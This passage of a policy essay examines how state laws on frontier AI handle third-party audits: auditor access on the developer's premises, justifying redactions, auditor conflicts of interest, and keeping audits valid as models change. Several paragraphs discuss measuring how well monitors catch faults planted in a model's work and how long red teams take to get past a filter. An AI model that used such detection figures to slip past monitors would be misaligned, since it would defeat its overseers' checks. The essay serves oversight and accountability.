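Illinois lets a developer make auditors work on the developer's premises and forbid them to take notes, make copies or remove anything. These restrictions reduce leaks, but they make it difficult for auditors to recalculate estimates or rerun tests. A sensible compromise would be a secure workspace on site, with computing power, access to the model and tools the auditor has chosen. The auditor's notes could stay there, as long as the developer couldn't read or delete them.

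Readers also need to know how much the withheld information matters. Illinois and New York require developers to describe and justify their redactions in published documents, as far as they safely can. California's AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list any material gaps in the evidence or access, but the report goes to the client, which doesn't have to publish it. It would be better for the auditor to state publicly whether the withheld information supports the developer's conclusion, weakens it or makes no difference.

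When a risk report contains dangerous information, the developer can often publish the numbers and withhold the details. Publishing that monitors caught 48 of 60 planted faults wouldn't show anybody how to avoid detection. The number of hours a red team needed to get past a filter is more sensitive, because it could encourage attackers, but a developer could publish a broad range. Biosecurity specialists with suitable clearance would have to check the rest. If they agreed with the estimate, somebody outside the company would have verified it, even though the public couldn't.

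### Auditors paid by the company they audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The new laws deal with the crudest forms of this conflict of interest. Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating controls they materially designed, which would prevent a firm from fixing a developer's monitoring system and then certifying it.

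AB 1405 was weakened on one point in the legislature. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. SB 813, by contrast, became stricter. An early version would have given developers a legal defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their models, which could have created a market for easy certificates. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit, but the audit isn't conclusive.

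None of these laws stops the developer from choosing its own auditor, and experimental evidence suggests this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on a random selection of factories. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

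A similar system for AI would need a levy on developers and a public body to assign the auditors. Illinois and New York already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the levy has a precedent. Finding enough auditors would be harder because very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and assigning auditors at random achieves little when there are only two or three to choose from. California's list of designated verifiers could eventually provide a larger pool. Until then, the rechecking could be adopted on its own, with a second team repeating a small random part of each audit and publishing any differences.

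### Models that change between reports

An audit can be out of date before it is finished. Illinois requires one audit a year, but Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so two to four reports could appear between audits. Anthropic releases models even more often.

One remedy is to audit how the developer runs its tests, records incidents and calculates risk, as well as auditing the model itself. A later report would then need a full review only where something had changed. The developer could also state in advance which changes would invalidate its estimate, such as a new model, a doubling of internal use or a different monitoring system. Readers would then know when the estimate had expired, even if the next report wasn't due for months.

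The auditor still has to test whether old results apply to a new model. Suppose monitors caught 48 of 60 faults planted in the old model's work, but only 33 of 60 in the new model's. The drop from 80% to 55% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the developer could no longer use the old detection rate for the new model. An auditor can make this comparison fairly quickly, and it directly tests the continuity that Anthropic's argument still partly relies on.

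Auditors also need access to models after developers retire them, so that they can rerun an old test if a later incident casts doubt on it. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but not to keep the model itself. Requiring them to keep each audited version for the same period would cost them little, because storing a model is cheap compared with training it.
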